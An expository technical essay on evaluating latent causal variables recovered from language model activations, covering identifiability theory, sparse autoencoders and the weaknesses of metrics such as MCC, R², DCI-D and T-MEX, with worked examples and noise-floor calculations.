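# Evaluating recovered latent causal variables in neural networks when the true variables are unknown

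## What is being recovered and what is missing to check it

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden variables that produced a dataset and the influences between them. For example, the pixels a camera records depend on the positions of the objects in front of it. The aim is to recover those positions from the pixels and learn which objects push which. Some researchers now apply this idea to the inside of language models. The data are then the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, and the hidden variables are something like concepts ("this is a court judgment"). The method returns a set of these variables and a graph of the influences between them.

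Nobody has the true list of variables for a language model, so we cannot check recovered variables against it, as we could check distances estimated from a camera image with a tape measure. It is not even clear that a single correct list exists. A recovered graph may look sensible and still be one of many that fit the data equally well.

### Activations as a time series

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in Pythia-160M, a small open model). The vectors from one layer, taken in order across a text, form a time series in which token position serves as time. We write $x_t$ for the vector at token $t$.

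Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that such a series arises like this:

$$x_t = g(z_t), \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau>0} B_\tau\, z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here $z_t$ contains the values of $n$ latent variables at token $t$. The mixing function $g$ maps them to the observed activation. It is linear, so $g(z_t) = A z_t$ for some matrix $A$, and each column of $A$ is the direction in which one latent moves the activation. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of the matrix $B_\tau$ is the effect of latent $j$ at token $t-\tau$ on latent $i$ at token $t$. The nonzero entries of all the $B_\tau$ make up the lagged graph. The matrix $M$ contains the effects between latents at the same token, and its nonzero entries make up the instantaneous graph. Song and colleagues require the instantaneous graph to have no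 cycles, which means that one can number the latents so that each depends, within a token, only on lower-numbered ones. The noise $\epsilon_t$ is independent across tokens and latents, and represents whatever is not predicted by the other latents.

One of their illustrations comes from United States legal text, where "affirmed" typically follows "appeals" when a higher court confirms a lower court's decision. In a two-latent model with invented numbers, latent 1 is active on "appeals", latent 2 is active on "affirmed", and the gap is twelve tokens. Then $B_{12}$ has a single nonzero entry, say 0.6, in row 2, column 1, while the other lag matrices and $M$ are zero. The word "appeals" appears at token 3. Nothing earlier predicted it, so the noise supplies the whole value, $z_{3,1} = 1$. At token 15 the model gives $z_{15,2} = 0.6 \times 1 + \epsilon_{15,2}$. If the court affirmed and the latent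 is 1, history contributed 0.6 and the noise 0.4, but if the court reversed and the latent is 0, the noise was −0.6. An entry in $M$ would instead link two latents active on the same token, such as latents for month names and dates, both active on "March".

The researcher sees none of this directly, only $x_t$: a sum of two directions in unknown amounts, with the directions unknown too.

### What a sparse autoencoder does, and what B and M add

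The standard tool for pulling such a sum apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(z_t)$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, $z_t$ is the code for token $t$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty on dense codes, usually the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm). An encoder, typically a single layer, computes $z_t$ from $x_t$. Variants differ mainly in how they force sparsity; a TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary is normally overcomplete, with several times more directions than the activation has dimensions. One direction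 together with its activation on each token is a feature.

An SAE cannot represent that "appeals" makes "affirmed" more likely. Its error and penalty are both sums over tokens. Lubana and colleagues interpret the penalty as a prior over the codes, under which the codes at different tokens are independent draws from one distribution. Seeing latent 1 at token 3 therefore does not change the expectation for token 15.

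One could train an SAE first and then regress each feature on the earlier values of the others, which gives a kind of lagged graph. Song and colleagues use this as a baseline. Estimating $B$ and $M$ during training is a bigger change, because the pressure to find a simple graph then helps determine which directions become latents.

### The estimator of Song and colleagues

The procedure starts with a linear encoder, which turns $x_t$ into an estimate $\hat z_t$, and a linear decoder, which turns $\hat z_t$ back into $\hat x_t$. The squared difference between $x_t$ and $\hat x_t$ is the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_r$. Next, Song and colleagues run the assumed process backwards and take the noise to be whatever the graph leaves unexplained:

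$$\hat\epsilon_t = \hat z_t - \hat M \hat z_t - \sum_{\tau>0} \hat B_\tau\, \hat z_{t-\tau}$$

They penalise the L1 norm of this residual ($\mathcal{L}_n$), which amounts to assuming that the noise follows a Laplace distribution, with a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. A second L1 penalty, on the entries of $\hat B_\tau$ and $\hat M$ ($\mathcal{L}_s$), removes edges that are not needed to fit the data. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_r + \alpha \mathcal{L}_n + \beta \mathcal{L}_s$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set by hand.

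Earlier methods of this family assumed Gaussian noise, but the two-latent example shows why a linear method cannot. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees, to $u_1 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and rotating the columns of $A$ to match leaves every $x_t$ unchanged but changes the graph. The single edge, the entry of 0.6 in $B_{12}$, becomes four edges of size 0.3, two of them negative. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variances, the rotated noise is also independent Gaussian noise, so no noise penalty can distinguish the two descriptions. With unit-scale Laplace noise, however, the L1 penalty averages 2 in the original coordinates and about 2.12 in the rotated ones. The edge penalty is also lower in the original coordinates, at 0.6 against 1.2.

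The loss as Song and colleagues print it has no term that fixes the size of the latents. Halving the encoder weights and doubling the decoder weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the noise penalty. Something else has to fix the scale, and the weight decay in their training presumably helps. In their synthetic runs they force $\hat M$ to be lower triangular, which guarantees an acyclic graph but gives the estimator an ordering of the latents that it would otherwise have to find. On language model activations they add TopK filtering, allow lags of up to 20 tokens, and then merge the lag matrices by keeping the largest entry for each pair of latents. The lagged graph they interpret therefore shows that one latent precedes another within 20 tokens, but not by how many.

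### What identifiability promises

The rotated latents are one case of a general problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that any invertible remixing of the encoder's output leaves the reconstruction error unchanged if the decoder undoes it. Sparsity narrows the choice, but several sparse factorisations can still reach similar values of the objective, so an SAE with low error has found a sparse basis but not necessarily the only one.

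A model is identifiable when this freedom is limited to harmless changes. Under the definition Song and colleagues use, the latents are identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of activation sequences must have mixing matrices related by $\hat A = A P D$, where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. The latents are then unique except for their order and units. The units matter when reading a graph because they change its coefficients. If the estimator recovers the "affirmed" latent at twice its true size, the coefficient of 0.6 becomes 1.2. A zero coefficient stays zero, so rescaling doesn't add or remove edges, but ranking edges by strength makes sense only once the latents share a common scale.

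*On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem behind this for nonlinear mixing and nonlinear influences. It shows that the latents can be recovered up to reordering and a separate invertible distortion of each one. Song and colleagues specialise the theorem to the linear case, where the only distortion left is rescaling. The theorem rests on several assumptions, each with a fairly concrete meaning.

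Mixing must be invertible, so that no two settings of the latents give the same activation. With 768 latents and 768 dimensions, the mixing matrix is square and must have full rank. Song and colleagues also train with 3,072 latents, where invertibility is impossible in general, so they rely on sparsity. If only a few latents are active at once, the activation may still determine which ones. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) give conditions for this in a related setting, networks trained to classify. At most $k$ latents may be active at a time, and the matrix must not map any nonzero vector with $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries to zero (the spark condition). Two different $k$-sparse vectors differ in at most $2k$ entries, so the matrix then maps them to different activations. Zhou and Klindt also find that when the network has fewer dimensions than the labels effectively depend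 on, the encoding that minimises the loss is generically nonlinear.

Sufficient variability requires each earlier latent to change the distribution of the later ones in many different ways. Li and colleagues collect second and third derivatives of the log density into a vector and evaluate it at different values of the earlier latent. They require as many linearly independent vectors as the vector has entries. For $n$ latents, Song and colleagues' version requires $4n$ values plus one for every edge in the dependency network, which is more than 3,000 for 768 latents. A linear system with Gaussian noise does not meet this condition, because an earlier latent only shifts the mean of the later ones, so the derivatives are constant and the vector is the same at every value.

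Another assumption is that the latents have a smooth density that is positive everywhere. The Laplace distribution violates this slightly because its density has a corner at zero, but rounding the corner would fix that. The conflict is more serious in the overcomplete case, where latents outnumber dimensions. Exact sparsity makes the mixing invertible there, but a latent that is exactly zero on most tokens has no smooth density.

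The sparse latent process assumption concerns sparse connections between latents rather than sparse activity. Two latents are linked if they remain dependent after accounting for all the others. Li and colleagues call a latent's neighbour intimate if it is also linked to all of that latent's other neighbours, and in the version Song and colleagues use, no latent may have an intimate neighbour. Their example is a chain of three latents at one token, 1–2–3. Latent 2 is latent 1's only neighbour, so it is trivially intimate, and the theorem cannot separate the two. For the same reason, it cannot separate latent 3 from latent 2. If an earlier latent influences latent 1 but not latent 2, latent 1 has two neighbours with no link between them, which makes it identifiable. A later latent influenced only by latent 3 makes latent 3 identifiable in the same way. The time series therefore helps because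 the surrounding tokens provide distinguishing links that a single token lacks.

These conditions determine the latents and the undirected links between them. Lagged edges run from earlier to later latents. To direct an instantaneous edge, the theorem needs one more assumption, that two latents linked at the same token do not have identical sets of earlier parents. Suppose an earlier latent $k$ influences $j$ but not $i$. If $i$ causes $j$, then $k$ and $i$ are separate causes of $j$ and are independent until one conditions on $j$. If $j$ causes $i$, then $k$ affects $i$ through $j$, and conditioning on $j$ makes $k$ and $i$ independent. One can distinguish these cases from the data, but only if such a $k$ exists.

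*Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2022) derives the lagged relations directly from the recovered latents, provided that no hidden variable outside the set drives two of those inside it. In the legal example, a latent for "this document is an appellate opinion" would raise both "appeals" and "affirmed". If the set omits that latent, an edge appears between the two words even though there may be no causal relation between them.

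### From the theorem to a trained model

None of this guarantees that a particular set of trained weights has recovered the true variables. The theorem concerns a model that reproduces the distribution of activations exactly with the fewest possible edges. A real training run fits a finite sample approximately, penalises the size of coefficients as a stand-in for the number of edges, and ends wherever gradient descent stops. Zhou and Klindt also state their guarantees for global minimisers of the loss. In the two-latent example, the noise penalty is only about 6% lower for the true coordinates than for the rotated ones, and Song and colleagues give that penalty a weight of 0.1 in their main language model runs, so a slightly better reconstruction elsewhere could outweigh the difference.

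It is just as hard to tell whether the assumptions hold, since nearly all of them concern latents that nobody observes, but some evidence from activations is relevant. Lubana and colleagues find that the preceding context accounts for much of the variance in a token's activation, which supports including lagged terms. They also find that the correlations between tokens change with position in the text and that activations grow richer as the context lengthens, which is hard to reconcile with using one fixed pair of $B$ and $M$ for every position.

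Joshi and colleagues list the step from low loss to identifiability as a common unsupported inference in interpretability research. They do not conclude that guarantees are useless. Researchers can use a guarantee to identify which assumption to test and what kind of failure to expect if that assumption is false. That seems the right way to use this one.

### Variables, graph and use

Claims about a recovered causal graph usually conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the variables are right, whether the graph is right, and whether the network uses either.

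The recovered latent variables are correct if each one matches one true latent, up to order and scale. When an experimenter has built the true latents into the data, the mean correlation coefficient measures this directly by pairing each recovered latent with a true one and averaging the correlations. This coefficient can't be computed for a language model because the true latents are unknown.

Getting the graph right depends on getting the variables right, as shown by the rotation that turned one edge into four. Even with the correct variables, the estimator can miss an edge whose lag is longer than its window, reverse an instantaneous edge, or add a false edge between variables whose common cause is missing.

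A correct description of the activations may have no bearing on what the network computes from them. Joshi and colleagues distinguish being able to read a concept off the activations from the model's computation depending on it. Only an intervention, changing the latent and observing what happens, can test for that dependence. The distinction is especially important for the lagged graph. In a standard transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the vector at a given layer and token comes from the layers below, at that token and earlier ones, and not from earlier vectors in the same layer. While the model reads a fixed text, editing the "appeals" latent at token 3 therefore cannot change the "affirmed" latent at token 15 in that layer, whatever the coefficient in $B$. Any effect has to appear in later layers or in the output. An edge in $B$ may accurately describe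 how the two latents vary together even though the network has no corresponding causal connection.

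## Scoring recovered variables against known ones

Experimenters who generate activations from latents they chose can compare the true and recovered values token by token. The comparison must ignore differences in the latents' order and units, which identifiability does not determine. Common scores vary in which other differences they ignore, so the same encoder can get 0.89 on one and 0.08 on another.

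The most common score for comparing recovered variables with known ones is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and the closely related problem of nonlinear independent component analysis. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, $R^2$ in nine and DCI in two.

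### Computing MCC

Suppose there are $d$ true latents and $m$ recovered ones, with values for $n$ tokens. (From here on, $n$ counts samples rather than latents.) The calculation starts with the Pearson correlation between every true latent and every recovered latent, which gives a $d \times m$ matrix. Correlation ignores units, and taking absolute values removes the sign as well. The next step gives each true latent a recovered latent of its own, choosing the pairing with the largest total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. MCC is the average over the pairs:

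$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\,\text{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

where $\pi$ assigns a different recovered latent to each true one.

The matching step matters when several recovered latents resemble the same true one. Suppose true latent 1 correlates at 0.9 and 0.8 with recovered latents 1 and 2, and true latent 2 correlates with them at 0.8 and 0.1. Choosing the highest correlation first pairs true latent 1 with recovered latent 1, which leaves a pair with a correlation of 0.1 and gives an average of 0.5. The optimal matching swaps the pairs, and the average rises to 0.8.

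A score of 1 means that each true latent has an exact linear copy among the recovered ones, in any order and with any nonzero scale, positive or negative. Some papers use Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, so any monotone distortion of a latent also scores 1.

The formula still works when $m$ is larger than $d$, and *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way in a benchmark of rendered images and videos with known causal variables. Leftover recovered latents then have no effect on the score. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) defines recovery in the overcomplete case more strictly, requiring every recovered variable to be zero or a multiple of one true variable, and every true variable to appear at least once. The set $(z_1, z_2, z_1 + z_2)$ has an MCC of 1 but fails this definition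 because its third member is a mixture.

### Activations or directions

Work on sparse autoencoders also uses the name MCC for a score that compares two dictionaries of feature directions. This dictionary MCC keeps the matching and averaging but replaces each correlation with the cosine similarity between two directions. It is called GT-MCC when one dictionary is the true one, and PW-MCC when both come from training runs.

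The two kinds of MCC can give different scores for the same model. An SAE with a perfect dictionary still has a low activation MCC if its encoder turns features on at the wrong tokens. Unlike cosines between fixed directions, correlations also depend on how the latents vary together in the data. When a paper reports "MCC = 0.8", readers therefore need to know which kind it used. Below, "MCC" without a qualifier means the version computed on activations.

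### What correlated latents do to the score

Most causal latents are correlated, because causes are correlated with their effects. Take two latents with unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and an encoder that returns

$$\hat z_1 = z_1 + 0.5\,z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = 0.5\,z_1 + z_2.$$

The covariance of $z_1$ and $\hat z_1$ is $1 + 0.5\rho$, and the variance of $\hat z_1$ is $1.25 + \rho$, so

$$\text{corr}(z_1, \hat z_1) = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}.$$

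The other matched pair has the same correlation, so this value is also the MCC. With the same encoder, the MCC is 0.89 at $\rho = 0$ and 0.99 at $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 0.9$ the two latents are nearly copies of each other, so mixing in some of the wrong one has little effect on the correlation, and even swapping the pairs would give a mean correlation of 0.95.

Correlation between the true latents can lower MCC as well as inflate it. It lowers MCC for the sum-and-difference encoder, $(z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$. Each latent has correlation $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the sum and, in absolute value, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ with the difference. The matching pairs one latent with the sum and the other with the difference, so MCC is the average of the two correlations. It falls from 0.71 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.60 at $\rho = 0.9$, and tends to 0.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

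This is a counterexample to a proposition in Joshi and colleagues that MCC tends to 1 for a linearly mixed encoder as $\rho$ approaches either 1 or −1. Their proof covers symmetric mixing, $(z_1 + \varepsilon z_2,\; \varepsilon z_1 + z_2)$, with $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1. For other mixtures, the limit depends on the weights. As $\rho$ approaches 1, a recovered latent $a z_1 + b z_2$ approaches $(a+b) z_1$, whose correlation with $z_1$ is perfect unless $a + b = 0$, as in the difference $z_1 - z_2$.

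Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained encoder, but partial cancellation affects MCC at realistic correlations. For the encoder $(z_1 - 0.8 z_2,\; z_2 - 0.8 z_1)$, MCC is 0.78 at $\rho = 0$, 0.63 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.88 at $\rho = 0.99$. MCC approaches 1 as $\rho \to 1$, consistent with the proposition, but it stays below its value at $\rho = 0$ for most of the range between 0 and 1.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the effect by simulation. In all their experiments, they define the encoder with a formula instead of training one, so a strange score can only come from the metric. By default, they use five latents and 1,000 samples and average over five seeds. For this test, they drew Gaussian latents with equal pairwise correlations and compared a perfect encoder with a dense random linear mixture. MCC for the mixture rose with the correlation, reaching 0.97 in the worst case. Inflation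 therefore seems typical for random mixtures, though it isn't guaranteed.

Their measure of how badly an encoder mixes the latents is less convincing. They use the condition number of the mixing matrix (the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor) and treat a value of 1 as no mixing. But the sum-and-difference encoder has condition number 1 and mixes the latents completely, while the encoder with weights 1 and 0.5 mixes them less and has condition number 3.

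Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, that MCC can reach its maximum of 1 even when some recovered latents are mixtures of the true ones. In their three-latent example, one recovered latent is a multiple of $z_1$ and the other two are mixtures of $z_2$ and $z_3$ with nonzero weights. MCC can't be 1 here, because an absolute correlation of 1 requires one variable to be an exact linear function of the other, and a mixture of $z_2$ and $z_3$ is not a linear function of either unless they are perfectly correlated. With weights of 1 and 0.5, MCC is $(1 + 0.89 + 0.89)/3 = 0.93$ when $z_2$ and $z_3$ are uncorrelated, and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. If the mixtures are instead the sum and difference of $z_2$ and $z_3$, MCC is 0.80 in the uncorrelated case and 0.73 in the correlated one. The formula that Joshi and colleagues derive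 for the same arrangement also stays below 1. I would still take the warning seriously, because most readers would accept 0.99 as near-perfect recovery.

### R-squared and DCI disentanglement

$R^2$ measures how well the recovered latents capture the information in the true ones, regardless of how they divide it up. The experimenter fits a regression that predicts each true latent from all the recovered latents, measures the share of variance it explains on held-out data, and averages over the true latents. With linear regression, any invertible linear mixture of the true latents scores 1. Both two-latent encoders above have $R^2 = 1$ at every $\rho$ below 1. The score is negative when the regression predicts the held-out data worse than the mean would. Chen and colleagues report −6.77 for one method after they gave it wrong labels for the scenes in its training images.

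Their benchmark shows how much $R^2$ and MCC can differ. On three rendered physics scenes, a contrastive learning method averaged 0.97 on $R^2$ and 0.43 on MCC. A supervised network trained on the true latents reached 0.99 on both, so the images contain enough information to separate the variables. The contrastive method recovered that information but left the variables mixed, and its theory guarantees no more than this.

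Some authors instead compute $R^2$ for a single recovered latent against each true one, hoping for a high value for the matching latent and low values for the others. Yao and colleagues show why this fails when the latents are causally related. If $\hat z_1$ is an exact copy of $z_1$, and $z_2$ depends linearly on $z_1$ with correlation 0.9, then $\hat z_1$ explains 81% of the variance of $z_2$, even though it contains no information about $z_2$ beyond what $z_1$ provides.

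DCI is a set of three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The disentanglement part (DCI-D) is the one people usually quote. It also begins by training a model, called a probe, to predict the true latents from the recovered ones. It then looks at how much each recovered latent contributes to each prediction. If $R_{ij}$ is the importance of recovered latent $i$ for predicting true latent $j$, dividing by the row total gives a distribution $p_{j|i}$, and the score for latent $i$ is

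$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(p_{\cdot|i})}{\log d}$$

where $H$ is the entropy. A recovered latent that helps to predict only one true latent scores 1. One that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The overall score weights each $D_i$ by the total importance of latent $i$. DCI-D therefore forgives order, scale and exact duplicates, and with a flexible probe it also forgives nonlinear distortion.

For the encoder with weights 1 and 0.5, the exact linear solution is $z_1 = 1.33\,\hat z_1 - 0.67\,\hat z_2$, and the solution for $z_2$ swaps the two coefficients. Using the absolute coefficients as importances, each recovered latent has two thirds of its importance on one true latent and a third on the other. The entropy is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1, so DCI-D is 0.08. Cutting the unwanted weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises DCI-D only to 0.56, while MCC at $\rho = 0$ rises to 0.995. This fits the simulations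 of Joshi and colleagues, where DCI-D dropped to near zero for mixed encoders, which they call a false negative. I think the score should fall, since these encoders do fail to separate the latents, but it can't distinguish moderate mixing from complete mixing.

DCI-D also depends on the choice of probe. If $z_2 = z_1^3$ and the encoder is perfect, gradient-boosted trees can predict either latent from either recovered variable, which spreads importance across both variables and lowers DCI-D. A linear probe avoids this because the exact copy of each latent predicts it perfectly.

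### T-MEX

Yao and colleagues designed the Test-based Measurement EXclusivity score (T-MEX) for correlated latents. It tests whether a recovered latent still depends on $z_i$ when all the other true latents are held fixed. An exact copy of $z_1$ is correlated with $z_2$, but once $z_1$ is fixed, the copy gives no further information about $z_2$, while the mixture $z_1 + 0.5 z_2$ does.

The procedure needs a matrix $V$ that says which true latents each recovered latent is supposed to depend on. For one-to-one recovery, $V$ has a single 1 in each row and column. For every pair, the experimenter then tests the hypothesis

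$$\hat z_j \perp z_i \mid \text{all other true latents}$$

where $\perp$ means independence. A rejection puts a 1 in a second matrix, $\hat W$. T-MEX is the number of entries in which $V$ and $\hat W$ differ, so lower is better. It forgives any invertible distortion of a latent, and also mixing within a group of latents if $V$ allows it.

A correct encoder won't always score 0, because the tests can be wrong. If each test falsely detects a dependence with probability at most $\alpha$ and detects a real one with probability at least $\beta$, the encoder's expected score is at most $\alpha n_0 + (1-\beta) n_1$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of zeros and ones in $V$.

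The simulation in the paper has five variables related by linear equations with Gaussian noise. Two are observed, $z_4$ and $z_5$, and the aim is to estimate the effect of $z_4$ on $z_5$. The latent $z_1$ influences both, so the estimate has to adjust for it using a recovered latent, which should depend on $z_1$ and not on $z_2$ or $z_3$. Model A trained for 50,001 steps and model B for 51. Model C is model A's output with $0.2 z_2 - 0.1 z_3$ added. Each score is an average over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples, and the $R^2$ columns show how well the recovered latent predicts each true latent.

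| Model | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $z_1$ | $R^2$ for $z_2$ | $R^2$ for $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B: barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C: A plus contamination | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The equations predict model A's $R^2$ values. Substituting them into one another makes $z_2$ equal to $3 z_1$ plus noise of variance 3, so a perfect copy of $z_1$ explains $9/12 = 75\%$ of the variance in $z_2$. It also explains $16/20 = 80\%$ of the variance in $z_3$. Someone who saw only these numbers might think model A had mixed all three latents. Model A's T-MEX of 0.12 is close to 0.10, the bound for two unwanted dependencies tested at the 5% level with perfect detection.

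Model C scores well on $R^2$ for $z_1$, yet it has both unwanted dependencies in every dataset. These dependencies matter for the task because $z_2$ and $z_3$ are downstream of the outcome $z_5$, and adjusting for an effect of the outcome biases the estimate. Yao and colleagues find that, across the three models, the bias in the estimated effect follows T-MEX but not $R^2$.

T-MEX counts dependencies without measuring their size. A trained encoder always has some slight contamination, and a good test will detect it given enough samples, so more data can make the same encoder look worse. When the conditioning variables are continuous, no valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence. The test in this simulation, for example, compares conditional means, so it misses a dependence that affects only the variance.

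A large number of latents is another difficulty. With 768 true and 768 recovered latents, there are 589,824 tests, each of which conditions on 767 variables. At the 5% level, a perfect encoder would produce about 29,000 false rejections. The paper recommends correcting for multiple testing when all the tests share one sample. This would remove most of the false rejections, but the tests would then miss weaker dependencies.

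If the true latents are known and the mixing is linear, a simpler check is to regress each recovered latent on all the true latents and look at the coefficients. For the first encoder, these are 1 and 0.5 at every $\rho$, which shows that the encoder mixes the latents and by how much.

The following table gives all the scores for the two-latent encoders. Dictionary MCC assumes that the true directions are orthogonal and have equal length, and T-MEX assumes error-free tests.

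| Score | Weights 1 and 0.5, $\rho = 0$ | Weights 1 and 0.5, $\rho = 0.9$ | Sum and difference, $\rho = 0$ | Sum and difference, $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Dictionary MCC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $R^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DCI-D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| T-MEX (0 is best) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only MCC changes with $\rho$. I wouldn't discard it for this, because it is also the only activation-based score in the table that clearly differs between the two encoders.

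### Missing, redundant and split latents

So far the number of recovered latents has equalled the number of true ones. In a second test, Joshi and colleagues took ten independent latents, kept some perfectly and dropped the rest. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one was kept, while $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number kept.

The MCC result depends on what the average is taken over, which papers rarely mention. This implementation averages over the matched pairs, and with one recovered latent there is only one pair. Dividing by the number of true latents instead, so that an unmatched latent counts as zero, would give 0.1. The paper proves that DCI-D tends to 1 as the sample grows, because a latent that nothing predicts has no importance and so no weight in the average, but DCI-D declines steadily in the plotted experiment.

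An encoder can omit a latent without losing information if the other latents determine it. The paper's example is an electrical circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage, so temperature and current determine the other two variables. When $z_2 = z_1^3$, $R^2$ and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 after the encoder dropped $z_2$. When the redundant latent depended jointly on two others, $R^2$ and DCI-D penalised the omission as if information had been lost. MCC stayed at 1.0, but it had also stayed there when the dropped latents were independent. If $z_k = z_i z_j$, with $z_i$ and $z_j$ independent and centred on zero, then $z_k$ is uncorrelated with both of them, even though they determine it completely. I expect this problem to arise in language, where one concept is often a combination of two others.

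The third test used more recovered latents than true ones, up to ten times as many. Exact duplicates lowered no score, but splitting each latent into several different variables lowered MCC. With two pieces, the encoder represented each latent only by its sine and cosine, which together determine the latent, although neither is a good linear match for it. With more than two, the encoder divided the latent's range into intervals and gave each interval its own recovered variable, a little like an SAE with several narrow features for one broad concept. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two pieces per latent to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI-D stayed near 1.

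For a dense linear mixture, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many recovered latents as true ones to about 0.80 with ten times as many. It should not have risen, because the mixing was no less thorough. An overcomplete dictionary can therefore have a low MCC because it splits latents, or a high DCI-D because it is large. Using both scores at least makes it possible to notice these effects.

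### The score of pure noise

The last of the four tests replaced the recovered latents with random numbers unrelated to the true latents. $R^2$ stayed near zero throughout, but MCC was 0.83 when there were half as many recovered latents as samples ($m/n = 0.5$) and equal numbers of true and recovered latents. The paper concludes that MCC is unreliable once $m/n$ reaches about 0.1.

Noise scores above zero because the matching step searches for the best of many candidates. Over $n$ independent samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that it exceeds a value $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$, leaving out factors that matter little here. With $m$ candidates, the expected number above $t$ is $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. This drops to one at

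$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}$$

with the natural logarithm, so the best of $m$ unrelated candidates has a correlation of about this size. If $m$ is much larger than $d$, the true latents hardly compete for candidates, and the average over pairs is about the same. This is the noise floor of MCC.

The floor depends on $\log m$ divided by $n$, and not on $m/n$. The paper's own values for the floor, 0.21 at $m/n = 0.1$ and 0.48 at $m/n = 0.5$, correspond to $m = 10$ with 100 and 20 samples. At the width of a language model the picture is quite different:

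| $m$ | $n$ | $m/n$ | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The rule therefore doesn't carry over to $m = 4{,}096$, where it would require about 41,000 samples and give a floor of 0.02. With only 500 samples, the floor is already lower than the one the rule allows for ten latents. An MCC of 0.9 from 500 samples at this width is not due to noise, though an MCC of 0.2 might be.

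I also have doubts about the 0.83 figure. With ten candidates and 20 samples, the best unrelated candidate should have a correlation of about 0.42 on average, and competition between the true latents can only lower the MCC. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between their formula and their measurements partly to heavy tails in small samples. But a correlation can't exceed 1, and its tails are lighter than those of the normal approximation. Either the 0.83 comes from a different setting than the one the formula describes, or something else raised the score.

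The formula is still unsafe for language data, where two of its assumptions fail. One is that neighbouring tokens are independent. If a true and a recovered latent each have a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent tokens, and this decays geometrically with distance, the variance of their chance correlation is about 9.5 times larger than it would be if tokens were independent. For 4,096 latents and 8,192 tokens, that raises the floor from 0.05 to 0.14.

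Sparse latents cause a different problem, because accidental overlaps between them can raise the MCC. Suppose every true and recovered latent is active, at equal strength, on just four of the 8,192 tokens. Two latents that share one active token have a correlation of about 0.25. With 4,096 candidates, each true latent averages about eight such overlaps, so chance alone produces an MCC of about 0.25. Measuring this chance level on the actual data is more reliable than calculating it from a formula. To do this, the recovered series can be shifted by a large random number of tokens, which breaks its alignment with the true latents but keeps its sparsity and, except where the ends join, its dependence over time.

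Noise is also a very weak baseline, since even an untrained encoder has access to the activations. With two uncorrelated latents of equal variance, a rotation by a random angle has an average MCC of 0.90 and never scores below 0.71. An MCC of 0.9 in a synthetic experiment with two latents is therefore no evidence of recovery. The average for a random rotation falls as the number of latents grows, and is roughly 0.13 for 768.

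### What to report with an MCC

Readers of an MCC on synthetic data need to know whether it compares activations or directions, and whether unmatched true latents count as zero. The score should come with two null baselines computed by the same code, one from time-shifted copies of the recovered latents and one from a random linear map of the same activations. The random map is the harder baseline to beat when there are few latents.

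Researchers should report the sample size and the number of separate texts or sequences alongside the score, because 8,000 consecutive tokens provide fewer independent observations than 8,000 scattered ones. For sparse latents, the number of tokens on which each latent is active is more informative than the total. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, MCC stabilized by about 100 samples in most settings with five latents, while DCI-D took around 500.

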